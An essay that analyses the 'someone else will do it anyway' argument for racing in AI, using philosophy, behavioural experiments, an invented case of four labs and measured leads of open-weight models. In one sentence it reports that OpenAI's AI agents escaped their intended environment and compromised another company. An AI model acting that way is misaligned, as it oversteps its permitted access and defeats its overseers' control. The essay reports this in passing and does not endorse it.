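# The "someone else will do it anyway" argument for racing in AI, and whether market structure or export controls weaken it

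## What the argument says and who uses it

People use the "someone else will do it anyway" argument to justify taking a risk they would rather avoid, or giving up something valuable. They claim that if they hold back, a rival will do the same thing almost as soon, so their restraint would prevent no harm and would give the rival the lead. The argument is common in business and the arms trade, and AI companies, their suppliers and governments now use it to explain why they move so fast.

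AI companies need such a defence because many of the people who build the technology think it is dangerous. Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported in TIME (2023) that in her 2022 survey of more than 550 AI researchers, nearly half put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence, such as human extinction, at 10% or more. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend) well enough to keep growing its models at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), a philosophy teacher reports that students who have grasped the danger ask why the work goes on, and that the standard reply is that AI is an arms race. The same essay cites a February 2026 Pew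 poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

### Who uses it

AI labs argue that if they don't build powerful AI, a rival will. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that if one company does not build it, "others will do so nearly as fast". He argues that the recipe is very simple and requires little more than the right data and enough raw computation. The argument predates Anthropic. In May 2015, shortly before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman, now its chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first.

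Suppliers argue that if they don't sell a product, a rival will, or the customer will make its own. In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, on whether the company should sell AI chips to China. Huang answered that "it's a chip that they can make themselves". Patel doubted that Chinese chips would replace Nvidia's one for one. This is the right point to question in a supplier's argument, because the customer's alternative may not be as good.

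Governments say that the other country will get there first. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, according to Axios. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. This goes further than saying that restraint is useless, because he was treating who wins as more important than any risk the race creates. Amodei combines the company's version of the argument with the government's. He says that even if every company in the democracies slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on.

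Arms sellers and weapons scientists argued this way long before AI. Governments that sell weapons to unsavoury customers have often said that the customer would otherwise buy from a competitor. Fear of a German atomic bomb drew many physicists into the American bomb project, among them Leó Szilárd, who had helped write Albert Einstein's warning to President Roosevelt in 1939. But the same fear also led Szilárd to try to keep nuclear research out of the journals so that it would not help Germany, as Grace recalls in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022).

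Users of the argument in AI are also split. Some conclude that they should race, meaning that they should develop or release faster, and accept more risk, than they would without rivals. Others conclude that somebody should bind all the rivals at once. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models far outstripped safety research, one executive explained that competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Seven months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The belief that one firm cannot stop AI by stopping itself therefore does not settle whether that firm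 should race. It counts against unilateral restraint, where one firm slows without any promise from its rivals, but may support joint restraint, where several slow under a shared agreement or a rule that binds them all.

### The arms-race comparison and its critics

Most versions compare AI development to an arms race, a comparison Grace sets out before arguing against it. In an arms race, two countries spend money on weapons without either gaining an advantage, but neither can stop because the one that did would lose. The worry with AI is that if a safer lab pauses, a more reckless one will end up controlling the outcome.

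Grace objects that somebody can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI. Grace instead compares the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint and would be less careful, so it is better to sprint first. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace grants that the companies describe themselves as racing and are certainly going fast, but denies that going fast is clearly good for them, even selfishly. The strength of this objection depends on how likely disaster is and how much a slower pace would improve safety. It should move someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in ten much more than someone who puts it at one in a thousand.

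Another criticism is that someone else may not do it anyway. Grace lists technologies that look valuable but that the world has held back over safety or ethics, including human cloning and the genetic alteration of humans. Countries barely pursue these even though they have no explicit agreement to abstain, and a scientist in China who used gene editing on babies was sentenced to prison. The list is good evidence that lucrative technologies are not always developed. It is weaker evidence about AI, because Amodei puts the money at stake at trillions of dollars a year and several companies are already close to one another.

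The argument is also convenient for most of the people who make it. Nvidia earns money from chips, and a lab's managers get to keep building. Grace remarks that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people but a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to ask the people who use it for names, dates and figures.

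### An invented case

Suppose labs A, B and C are in one country and lab D is abroad. A leads B by 2 months, C by 4 and D by 8. A has found a safety problem that takes 6 months to fix. Its managers say that stopping is pointless because someone else will go ahead.

Real labs face similar situations. Axios reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development in August 2026 after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, another AI company. The invented case specifies how far apart the rivals are and how long the repair takes, which outsiders rarely know in a real case.

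All four are *frontier labs*, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are real examples. A's *lead* is the number of months before the next developer reaches A's current level. B is next, so A's lead is 2 months, though its lead over D alone is 8. The repair takes longer than A's lead over B or C but less time than its lead over D, so the argument depends heavily on whom the managers mean by "someone else".

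A lead is worth having partly because a firm can use the extra time to be more careful. Patel gave Huang an example from that same month. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Because Anthropic got there first, it could keep the model from the public while software makers patched the flaws. Amodei makes the same point about countries when he argues that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a "buffer" that they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. A's managers talk about their lead only as something to protect. They could also use it to make the repair, but the repair takes 6 months and B would catch up in 2.

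The *counterfactual* is what would have happened if a firm had not acted. A's managers claim that a world where A stops would look much the same as one where A carries on. Nobody can observe both worlds, so the evidence has to come from how far behind the rivals are, what they have announced, and how they behaved the last time somebody slowed down. *Replaceability* is the degree to which others would produce the same result if one firm held back. A is highly replaceable if B would arrive 2 months later with the same unsolved safety problem, and much less so if B would take a year or build its model in a way that avoids the problem.

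*Market structure* means how many rivals there are, how close they are to each other, and how easily new ones can enter. We can infer little from the number of rivals alone. If B, C and D are each a year behind A, there are still four labs, but A can finish its repair with a 6-month lead.

An *export control* is a government rule that forbids selling certain goods or know-how abroad, or requires a licence to do so. AI chips are the best-known case. The United States restricted the export of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China in 2022, and Nvidia designed a processor that met the new limits. In April 2025, according to Nvidia, the government then blocked the sale of some chips without a licence (Fortune, 2025). In the invented case, a control of this kind might lengthen D's 8 months, but it would not affect B and C, which are in the same country as A.

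D may not have to cover the distance alone, though. *Distillation* is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so once A sells access to a model, a rival that can collect enough of its answers can learn from them. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download and run, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are public. If B published such a model at A's present level, A's restraint would do very little to keep others from having that capability. Published research spreads capability too. An article in Lawfare points out that Google developed the transformer, a design for AI models, and published it in 2017, and that OpenAI then used it to take the lead.

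These channels complicate the managers' reasoning, because when D arrives depends partly on what A does. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives this as a reason for the United States to slow its own companies before any international deal exists, because Chinese companies would then have less capable American models to draw on and would slow down as well. The size of the effect depends on how much of D's progress comes from A.

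### What a judge of the argument has to find out

Anyone who has to decide whether A's managers are right, such as a regulator, board member or journalist, needs answers to six questions. They are in this order because each answer affects the later ones.

1. What exactly are the managers claiming? "Pointless" could mean that the harm would happen regardless, that it would be worse in a rival's hands, or only that A would lose money.

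2. Who would go ahead, and when? B in 2 months and D in 8 are different threats, and "someone" is not an answer.

3. How would the rivals respond if A stopped? B might speed up to take the lead. It might also ease off with nobody in front of it, or look for the same safety problem in its own models once A had announced it.

4. What does the number of rivals change? With B and C gone, A would have 8 months in hand and could make the repair. With ten labs where B is now, persuading any one of them would achieve little.

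5. What do controls change? An export control can delay D, but the managers may be thinking mainly of B.

6. Can the rivals hold back together? If A, B and C all stopped for 6 months and D kept to its present pace, D would still be 2 months short of A's current level when they started again.

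## Separating the claims inside the argument

When lab A's managers say that stopping would be pointless, they could mean that the harm will happen anyway ("no difference"), that a less careful rival will cause more harm ("worse hands"), or that A will lose something it needs ("lost position"). These claims need different evidence, and anyone who relies on both "no difference" and "worse hands" is probably contradicting themselves.

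### Three versions, written out

The "no difference" version goes like this:

1. If we hold back, somebody else will do the same thing.
2. The harm will then be just as great and come just as soon.
3. It isn't wrong to do something that leaves the harm as it would have been anyway.
4. So it isn't wrong for us to go ahead.

The first two premises are factual. We could refute them by showing that no rival is close, that the likely substitute would build something safer, or that the delay would be long enough to be useful. The third premise is moral, and no information about rivals can settle it. The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because it only permits A to go ahead. If the harm is the same either way, that gives A no more reason to go ahead than to stop, so A's actual reason must come from somewhere else.

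The "worse hands" version ends in a duty, and it needs more premises:

1. If we hold back, a rival will go ahead.
2. The rival is less careful than we are, so it will cause more harm.
3. By going ahead ourselves, we keep the rival out or make it behave better.
4. We ought to do whatever leads to less harm.
5. So we ought to go ahead.

People who use this version tend to argue for the second premise and skip the third. If A trains its next model, B can still train one, whereas a chemist with scruples who takes the only vacancy in a weapons laboratory keeps out a chemist without them. A therefore has to explain how its presence changes what B does, perhaps by leading customers to expect A's safety standards from everyone. Evidence that B is as careful as A would refute this version, and so would evidence that B would do the same thing at the same time whether or not A took part.

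The "lost position" version is the shortest:

1. If we hold back, we lose revenue, influence or the chance to do safety research on the best models.
2. That loss is worse than the harm we would add by going ahead.
3. So we should go ahead.

This claim can be true even if the harm would not happen anyway, since A could lose its customers to B even if B's product were perfectly safe. Its force depends on who would suffer from the loss. If only A's shareholders would, the people who bear the risk have no reason to accept the argument. If the public would, because A would have used its money and influence to make AI safer, then A should be able to show how it has used them so far and how much of its safety research needs a frontier model. Past pauses, such as OpenAI's in August 2026, are also useful evidence of how much a company loses by pausing.

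All three versions appear among the reasons against slowing AI down that Grace collected in 2022. Some people said slowing down was futile because "you'll probably just die a few years later". Others worried that criticism would discourage the most careful companies and let reckless ones build advanced AI first. Still others thought that safety-minded people could push AI companies towards safer choices from inside, but not from outside.

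### How speakers slide between them

In October 2016, members of the British parliament proposed suspending arms sales to Saudi Arabia after allegations that its forces had used British weapons in war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, replied that Britain would be "vacating a space that would rapidly be filled by other Western countries", and that those countries would have far fewer scruples about humanitarian law. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes the reply as an example of the "someone else will do it anyway" excuse. Johnson's first point implies that a suspension would make no difference, and his second that it would leave the trade in worse hands. He might have been right about either, but evidence for one is evidence against the other, because if the other sellers are much less scrupulous, it matters a great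 deal who sells.

The same categories apply to people who make the argument about AI. Jensen Huang's defence of selling chips to China is a "no difference" claim. So is Dario Amodei's point about rival companies, but his warning about authoritarian states is a "worse hands" claim. The Anthropic executive's explanation for dropping the pause pledge seems closest to a "lost position" claim.

Sliding between claims makes the argument hard to test. Suppose a board member asks A's managers to show that B's model would be just as dangerous. They answer that B is reckless. When asked for evidence of that, they say A can't influence anybody from third place. Both answers may be true, but neither defends the claim the board member asked about. Before anyone looks at the evidence, it helps to have the managers write down which harm and which rival they mean, and what A's going ahead would change.

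The version that governments use has even more packed into it. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates four claims that American advocates of racing usually run together:

- AI could give one superpower a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world.
- It would be good for the United States to be the country that gets it.
- The United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment.
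- Racing is still the best choice once other countries have reacted.

Someone could accept the first three claims and still reject the last, since a race can leave both countries worse off even if one finishes ahead. Mateusz notes that advocates more often avoid the problem by saying that China would race anyway. This uses a "no difference" premise to support a "worse hands" conclusion, and the premise needs its own evidence.

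### When consequences excuse

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes, have the most reason to take the excuse seriously. The philosopher Jonathan Glover did so in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His main example is a scientist who thinks it would be better if nobody researched chemical weapons, but takes a job researching them because someone else would otherwise take it. Most people distrust this reasoning, partly because it seems to excuse far too much. Glover points out that someone can always be found to work as a hired killer, so the same reasoning would seem to excuse taking that job.

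Even so, Glover defends the consequentialist position. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the paper, summarizes it this way: "If your action would genuinely make no difference, it isn't wrong." Glover objects that people believe their actions make no difference much more often than is true.

One mistake is to treat a small difference as no difference. Glover distinguishes two kinds of threshold. An election has an absolute threshold, because a candidate who is one vote short loses completely, and a vote that doesn't change the winner has no effect on the result. The other kind is a threshold of what people can notice. Running an electric heater during a power shortage might lengthen everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second, which nobody would notice, but enough heaters would lengthen it by hours.

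To show why unnoticeable harms still count, Glover imagines 100 armed bandits raiding a village of 100 people, each stealing one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 plates. Each plate holds 100 beans, so the villagers again go hungry, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any of them. Glover concludes that when 100 acts together cause a noticeable harm, we should count each act as causing a hundredth of it.

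If A stopped, that would have some effect even if B kept going. With B 2 months behind, the world would have up to 2 more months before anyone went past A's present level. That delay may not be worth what A would give up, but A's managers would have to argue that rather than treat the delay as zero.

Another mistake is to consider only whether the job gets done and ignore the other effects of refusing it. The chemist who refuses can look for more useful research. Refusing on principle may also slightly lower the standing of weapons work among scientists, and the person who takes the job instead will probably do nothing to raise it. A chemist who stays out can also campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Some of these effects can reinforce themselves, which Glover calls a spiral. When people see others abandoning a currency, they abandon it too, and its price falls further.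 Similarly, an AI lab that goes ahead gives its rivals one more reason to say that everybody is doing it, although we would need evidence to know how rivals actually respond.

Glover admits that these side effects won't always be enough. If the chemist is obscure, has a large family to support and has little chance of finding other work, a consequentialist may have to accept the excuse. A leading AI lab is in a very different position, because its rivals, its customers and several governments watch what it does.

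People often answer the excuse by asking what would happen if everyone reasoned that way. Glover doesn't think this helps. Drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that the action has to be described fully, including the fact that a qualified substitute is waiting. "What if every chemist who would certainly be replaced took the job?" then has the same answer as the question about one chemist. Leaving out the substitute can lead to dangerous conclusions. A country in a balance of threats might decide that it should disarm, and be destroyed because nobody else did. This is a fair objection to the view that A should stop simply because it would be good if all labs stopped.

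Derek Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have been fatal. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, but if that excused them, neither would have done anything wrong. Parfit limits the set to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, so his view doesn't blame every bystander.

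In the invented case, if A stops alone, B passes A's present level after 2 months. If A and B stop, C passes it after 4 months. If A, B and C all stop for the 6 months the repair takes, D still hasn't reached it. So A, B and C are the smallest group that could keep anyone from passing that level before the repair is finished. On Parfit's view, none of the three can use the other two as an excuse.

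A consequentialist can reply that this explains why the three labs together are doing wrong, but doesn't give A a reason to stop alone. One shooter who lowered his gun wouldn't have saved the victim. I think that's right, but if the labs are doing wrong together, A has a strong reason to try to get B and C to stop too.

Parfit also warned against ignoring small chances when the stakes are high. A one-in-a-million chance of failure is not negligible if a nuclear reactor has many parts that could fail. A must compare what it gains by going ahead with the harm it might prevent by stopping, multiplied by the chance of preventing it. If stopping has a 5% chance of preventing a disaster, A needs a gain worth at least a twentieth of the disaster's harm to justify going ahead. "Someone else will almost certainly do it" is therefore a much weaker defence for taking a catastrophic risk than for taking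 a minor one.

### Answering for your own acts

Other philosophers think this arithmetic misses the point. In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist in poor health with a young family. An older colleague offers to get him a post researching chemical and biological weapons. George objects, and the colleague replies that if he refuses, the work will go on anyway and the post will go to someone more zealous. The case contains all three versions of the argument, since George's family also needs the money.

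A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, would seemingly have to tell George to take the job. Williams thinks George may refuse. In his view, each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions, distinct from our responsibility for what others do because we didn't stop them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as trying to keep moral theory from alienating people from their deepest values and life projects. If George must give up his convictions whenever a less scrupulous chemist would take the job, then other people's bad intentions determine how he lives.

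Glover calls this refusal to take part the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's line that lies may come into the world, but not through me. He answers that someone else may suffer so that I can keep my hands clean. He retells a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel tries to pull a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire with an onion, because her one good deed was giving an onion to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that it is her onion, and it breaks. Glover also thinks we confuse judging people with judging acts. We can admire the honesty that makes somebody refuse and still think the refusal was a mistake.

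Williams's best reply is that his opponents misdescribe George's reluctance. George's unpleasant feeling expresses his judgement that the work is wrong, and he isn't refusing in order to avoid the feeling. A person who treated all such judgements as mere discomforts to be weighed would have lost his integrity in the most literal sense. Glover accepts part of this but points out that moral feelings can be mistaken. Someone might feel revulsion at animal experiments, consider what they do for medicine, and decide that the first reaction was excessive, without losing integrity.

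I don't think either side wins outright. Williams seems right that an act is still yours even if someone else would have done it in your place. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide Enron's losses and went to prison for it, said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it." But when the two outcomes differ enough, it is hard to believe that the difference shouldn't count at all. Williams's argument also fits people better than companies. An engineer at lab A may have convictions central to who they are, but the lab has a charter and investors, and it is less clear what integrity it would lose.

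### What people do when they have the excuse

Economists have tested how the excuse affects behaviour, often by offering people money to let a mouse die. *Morals in multi-unit markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2020) reports that in a 2013 experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, 45.9% of participants deciding alone were willing to have a mouse killed for €10, compared with 75.9% of those who traded in a market. This is weak evidence about the excuse, for two reasons. First, people in the market decided repeatedly, while those on their own decided only once. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the main result but attributed it to this repetition rather than to the market. Second, Ziegler and colleagues point out that each participant could trade at most one unit, so a trader who held back usually did reduce the number of deaths.

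Falk and colleagues tested the excuse more directly, with 252 participants, mostly university students. In one condition, 124 of them each decided the fate of one mouse, and could either save it or take €10 and have it gassed. The other 128 made the same choice in groups of eight, without knowing what the others chose. If even one of the eight took the money, all eight mice in the group died. The share willing to kill rose from 46.0% to 58.6%, and every group lost all its mice, whereas more than half survived when people decided alone. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have been gassed without the experiment, but participants learned this only afterwards.)

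Beliefs seem to explain much of the difference. People who thought it likelier that the other seven would all refuse, making their own choice decisive, were much less willing to kill. Falk and colleagues model the decision much like the calculation for lab A above. If *p* is the chance that your choice is decisive and *c* is how bad you think the deaths are relative to losing €10, a consequentialist takes the money when *p* × *c* is at most 1. Someone who is sure to be decisive takes it only if the deaths seem no worse than losing €10. At a 10% chance, they take it unless the deaths seem more than ten times as bad. The researchers estimated that about 14% of participants didn't reason this way and would refuse whatever the odds.

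A second experiment, with 481 participants, replaced the mice with a donation to a charity for children with cancer. Of the participants who decided alone, 39.7% kept €10 instead of giving €15 to the charity. In groups of eight, where the charity got €120 only if all eight agreed to give, 58.3% kept the money, and no group made the donation. When the groups played again, the share who kept the money rose another 12.5 percentage points, but it hardly changed among people deciding alone.

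In a further condition, the eight members chose in turn, knowing what earlier members had done. About 95% of members took the money if someone had already destroyed the donation, compared with about 32% if it was still intact. It's hard to blame the 95%, since refusing would have helped nobody. But the donation was destroyed only if someone took the money first, and this happened in 28 of the 30 groups.

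Ziegler and colleagues found an even larger effect in markets where each trade cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. When any trader could serve the whole market, so that others could easily replace someone who held back, 83% tried to make trades that brought tiny gains and destroyed much larger donations. The share was 32% when each person could trade up to three units and 16% when the limit was one. Participants rated the trades as about equally inappropriate in all three markets.

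This makes it doubtful that disapproval alone can limit the excuse, although other experiments are more encouraging. The 2017 draft of *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* reports that people didn't use the "replacement excuse" when a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral, but became more selfish when no such norm existed and someone else could take the opportunity. The published version (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) says only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm can limit the excuse. I suspect a norm helps most when it is clear and the person isn't competing with others who ignore it. AI labs currently meet neither condition, since they disagree about what counts as reckless and are competing hard.

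These experiments don't show whether the excuse is valid. In every charity group where people chose at the same time, at least two of the eight took the money, so no single person could have saved the donation. Everyone who thought "it won't matter what I do" was correct. Glover and Williams would still disagree about whether that made taking the money acceptable, and the number of people who took it doesn't settle their disagreement. The experiments also don't test the "worse hands" claim, because nobody could take the money more carefully than their replacement would have. And a student's choice about €10 may not tell us much about how a company would act with billions at stake.

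Falk and colleagues estimate that participants on average regarded the deaths of eight mice as about as bad as losing €71, yet in groups many of them took €10 each and the mice died. Everyone's prediction that someone would take the money came true partly because so many people acted on it, which is easy to miss from inside a lab.

### Which version lab A is using

Taken literally, the argument A's managers make is the "no difference" claim, which is false on the figures in the invented case. Stopping would cause a delay of up to 2 months, a third of the time the repair needs. The managers could defend the claim by showing that the delay would have no practical value, for example because no one else would use it to work on the problem, but they would then be making a claim about B and C as much as about A.

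The managers would have more trouble defending the "worse hands" claim. A proposes to go ahead without fixing a safety problem it knows about, which is poor evidence that A is the careful one. B may have the same problem without knowing it, in which case A could do some good just by telling B. The managers might answer that they will keep working on the fix while they develop the next model. They would then need to explain why the fix will be ready before the danger arises, and why A's going ahead would make B any safer.

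"Lost position" fits the facts best. If A stopped for 6 months and the others kept their present pace, B would end up 4 months ahead of A and C 2 months ahead, with D 2 months behind. A would fall from first place to third. The managers may think that loss is too great, but this is different from claiming that stopping is pointless. They should say what third place would cost in revenue and what A would no longer be able to do for safety. If they reply that the whole field would become more reckless without A in front, they are making the "worse hands" claim again and still need to give the board a comparison with B.

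## Finding out who else would do it, and how soon

"Someone else will do it anyway" is a prediction about when, but the people who make it rarely give a date. Lab A's managers could give one. From the figures in the invented case, they could calculate how much delay a pause would cause if the other labs keep their present speed.

### How long a pause delays the frontier

The frontier is the level of the most capable model anyone has. If only A stops for 6 months, B, which is 2 months behind, catches up after 2 months and then leads. Every later advance comes 2 months later than it would have if A had kept going, so the last 4 months of A's pause add no delay.

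A simple rule covers the other cases, provided the leader is one of the labs that stop. If *P* is the length of the pause and *L* is the leader's lead over the first developer that does not join, then:

delay = the smaller of *P* and *L*

| Who pauses for 6 months | Delay with D 8 months behind | Delay with D 3 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 2 months | 2 months |
| A and B | 4 months | 3 months |
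| A, B and C | 6 months | 3 months |

With D only 3 months behind, D would overtake the paused labs before C could, so C's agreement would gain nothing. The second half of the pause would gain nothing either, unless D joined.

Who joins first also matters. If B paused while A carried on, the frontier would not be delayed. If C joined A but B didn't, the delay would still be 2 months. C's managers could therefore truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve nothing, but that would be a bad reason to reject an agreement with A and B, because C's signature would raise the delay from 4 months to 6.

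Grace suspects that people dismiss delays like these because they habitually assume that a slowdown that can't last forever might as well not happen. But a temporary delay can be long enough to matter, as it was with penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until others did so 11 years later, in 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year around 1930.

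The rule doesn't account for changes in B's speed or for copying, which makes the real delay longer if D relies on A's models. The lead should also be measured between the best models the labs have, whether or not they have released them. If B has an unreleased model as good as A's, a pause by A alone causes no delay.

Uncertainty about the lead also shortens the expected delay. Suppose the 8-month lead over D is the average of two equally likely cases, 4 months and 12. A 6-month pause by A, B and C then causes a delay of 4 months in the first case and 6 in the second, or 5 on average. The delay can't be longer than the pause, so the longer lead doesn't make up for the shorter one.

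### Measured leads

Outsiders use test scores to estimate how far ahead the leaders really are. Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through a service the maker controls. Since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, this comparison also gives a rough idea of how far behind China is.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight model available on December 3, 2026, and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. He used the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) designed for comparing models over time. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored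 323 and was 177 days behind.

The 93-day figure depends partly on when Raschka calculated it. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Lags at launch have also varied a lot: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Alexander Barry, October 2026) uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines the results of several tests. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its score of 160 fell between those of GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. By October the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of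 the scores come from only a few tests.

Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, which compares models by points rather than dates. In October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57, Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 50 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 46. By November Anthropic had a newer model at 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Opus 5.5's 12-point lead over Kimi looks much larger than a 64-day lead, but the best open-weight model was only 3 points behind under the previous version of the index, before Artificial Analysis changed the tests. Now 60% of the index uses questions or answers that the testers keep private.

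Private tests matter because developers can train on public ones, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, put open models 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. It measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. Private tests could also exaggerate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty set-up there would lower the score.

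The lag also depends on the skill tested, though evaluators disagree about which skills have the longer lag. Epoch AI found an average lag of 4 months in general ability in the first part of 2026, shorter than its figure for cybersecurity. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found the reverse. It judged GLM-5.2, from June 2026, to be about as capable overall as a model from December 2025, but as good at cyber tasks as one from February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cyber lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

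So a company can quote 64 days to make its rivals look close or 10 months to make them look distant, and both figures come from careful work. For judging safety, the best figure usually comes from private tests of the particular skill that could do harm.

Even a good figure of this kind shows only how long ago someone first reached the level that followers have now. A's managers need to know when somebody will reach A's current level, which nobody can measure until it happens. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the Progress Index, and by December 3 no open-weight model had come within 30 points of it.

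Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from the public is a partial example of the forward-looking kind. Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch AI's cyber index in April 2026. Six months later the best open-weight model was still 5 points short, so Anthropic's restraint gave software makers at least half a year before anyone could download a model equally good at hacking. But Anthropic's lead over its nearest competitor was very short, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 162, that same April.

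A model that lags behind the best ones can still do harm. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could attack the Firefox browser using security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the model built working attacks on six versions, for about $1,000 each. By then, withholding a better model could no longer have prevented that particular harm.

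The leading American labs are closer to each other than they are to the open-weight developers. On Epoch AI's general index in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had 169 points and Gemini 4 Argon had 166. OpenAI's best score had risen by about 10 points in the six months since April, so at that rate a 3-point gap is a little under 2 months of progress. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Later that month, though, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different set of tests. A real lab in A's position probably leads its closest rival by weeks or a few months, and may not be sure that it leads at all.

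All of these figures are less certain because, as Raschka notes, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. For example, Artificial Analysis had already tested Kimi K3.1 Pro by October 27, eight days before its weights came out, so Moonshot was at most 56 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, rather than 64. The errors would cancel out if every lab held its models back for the same length of time, but if American labs hold theirs back for longer, perhaps for safety testing, their true lead is longer than public scores suggest. A regulator with access to the labs' internal results could settle this. A lab whose argument relies on a rival's secret progress should at least say why it believes that progress has happened.

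### Checking whether the rival is racing

A rival can be close behind and still not intend to go ahead. Governments have both overestimated and underestimated their rivals' intentions, sometimes for years.

The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable when it began. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and within months Germany had a uranium programme. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and handed the work to civilian researchers, who continued it on a small scale. The American bomb project was only then becoming a vast industrial effort. In November 1944, American investigators reached Strasbourg and found persuasive evidence of how little the Germans had achieved in the papers of a leading German physicist.

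Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had joined the atomic bomb project because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. Late in 1944 he heard that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and he asked to leave. In his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project" he recalled asking colleagues why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Work on the bomb continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test.

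When these scientists joined, "the Germans will do it anyway" was a sensible guess. By late 1944 it was false, but hardly anyone acted on this. People who use the argument about AI could guard against the same mistake by saying in advance what news about the rival would make them stop, and checking for it at fixed intervals.

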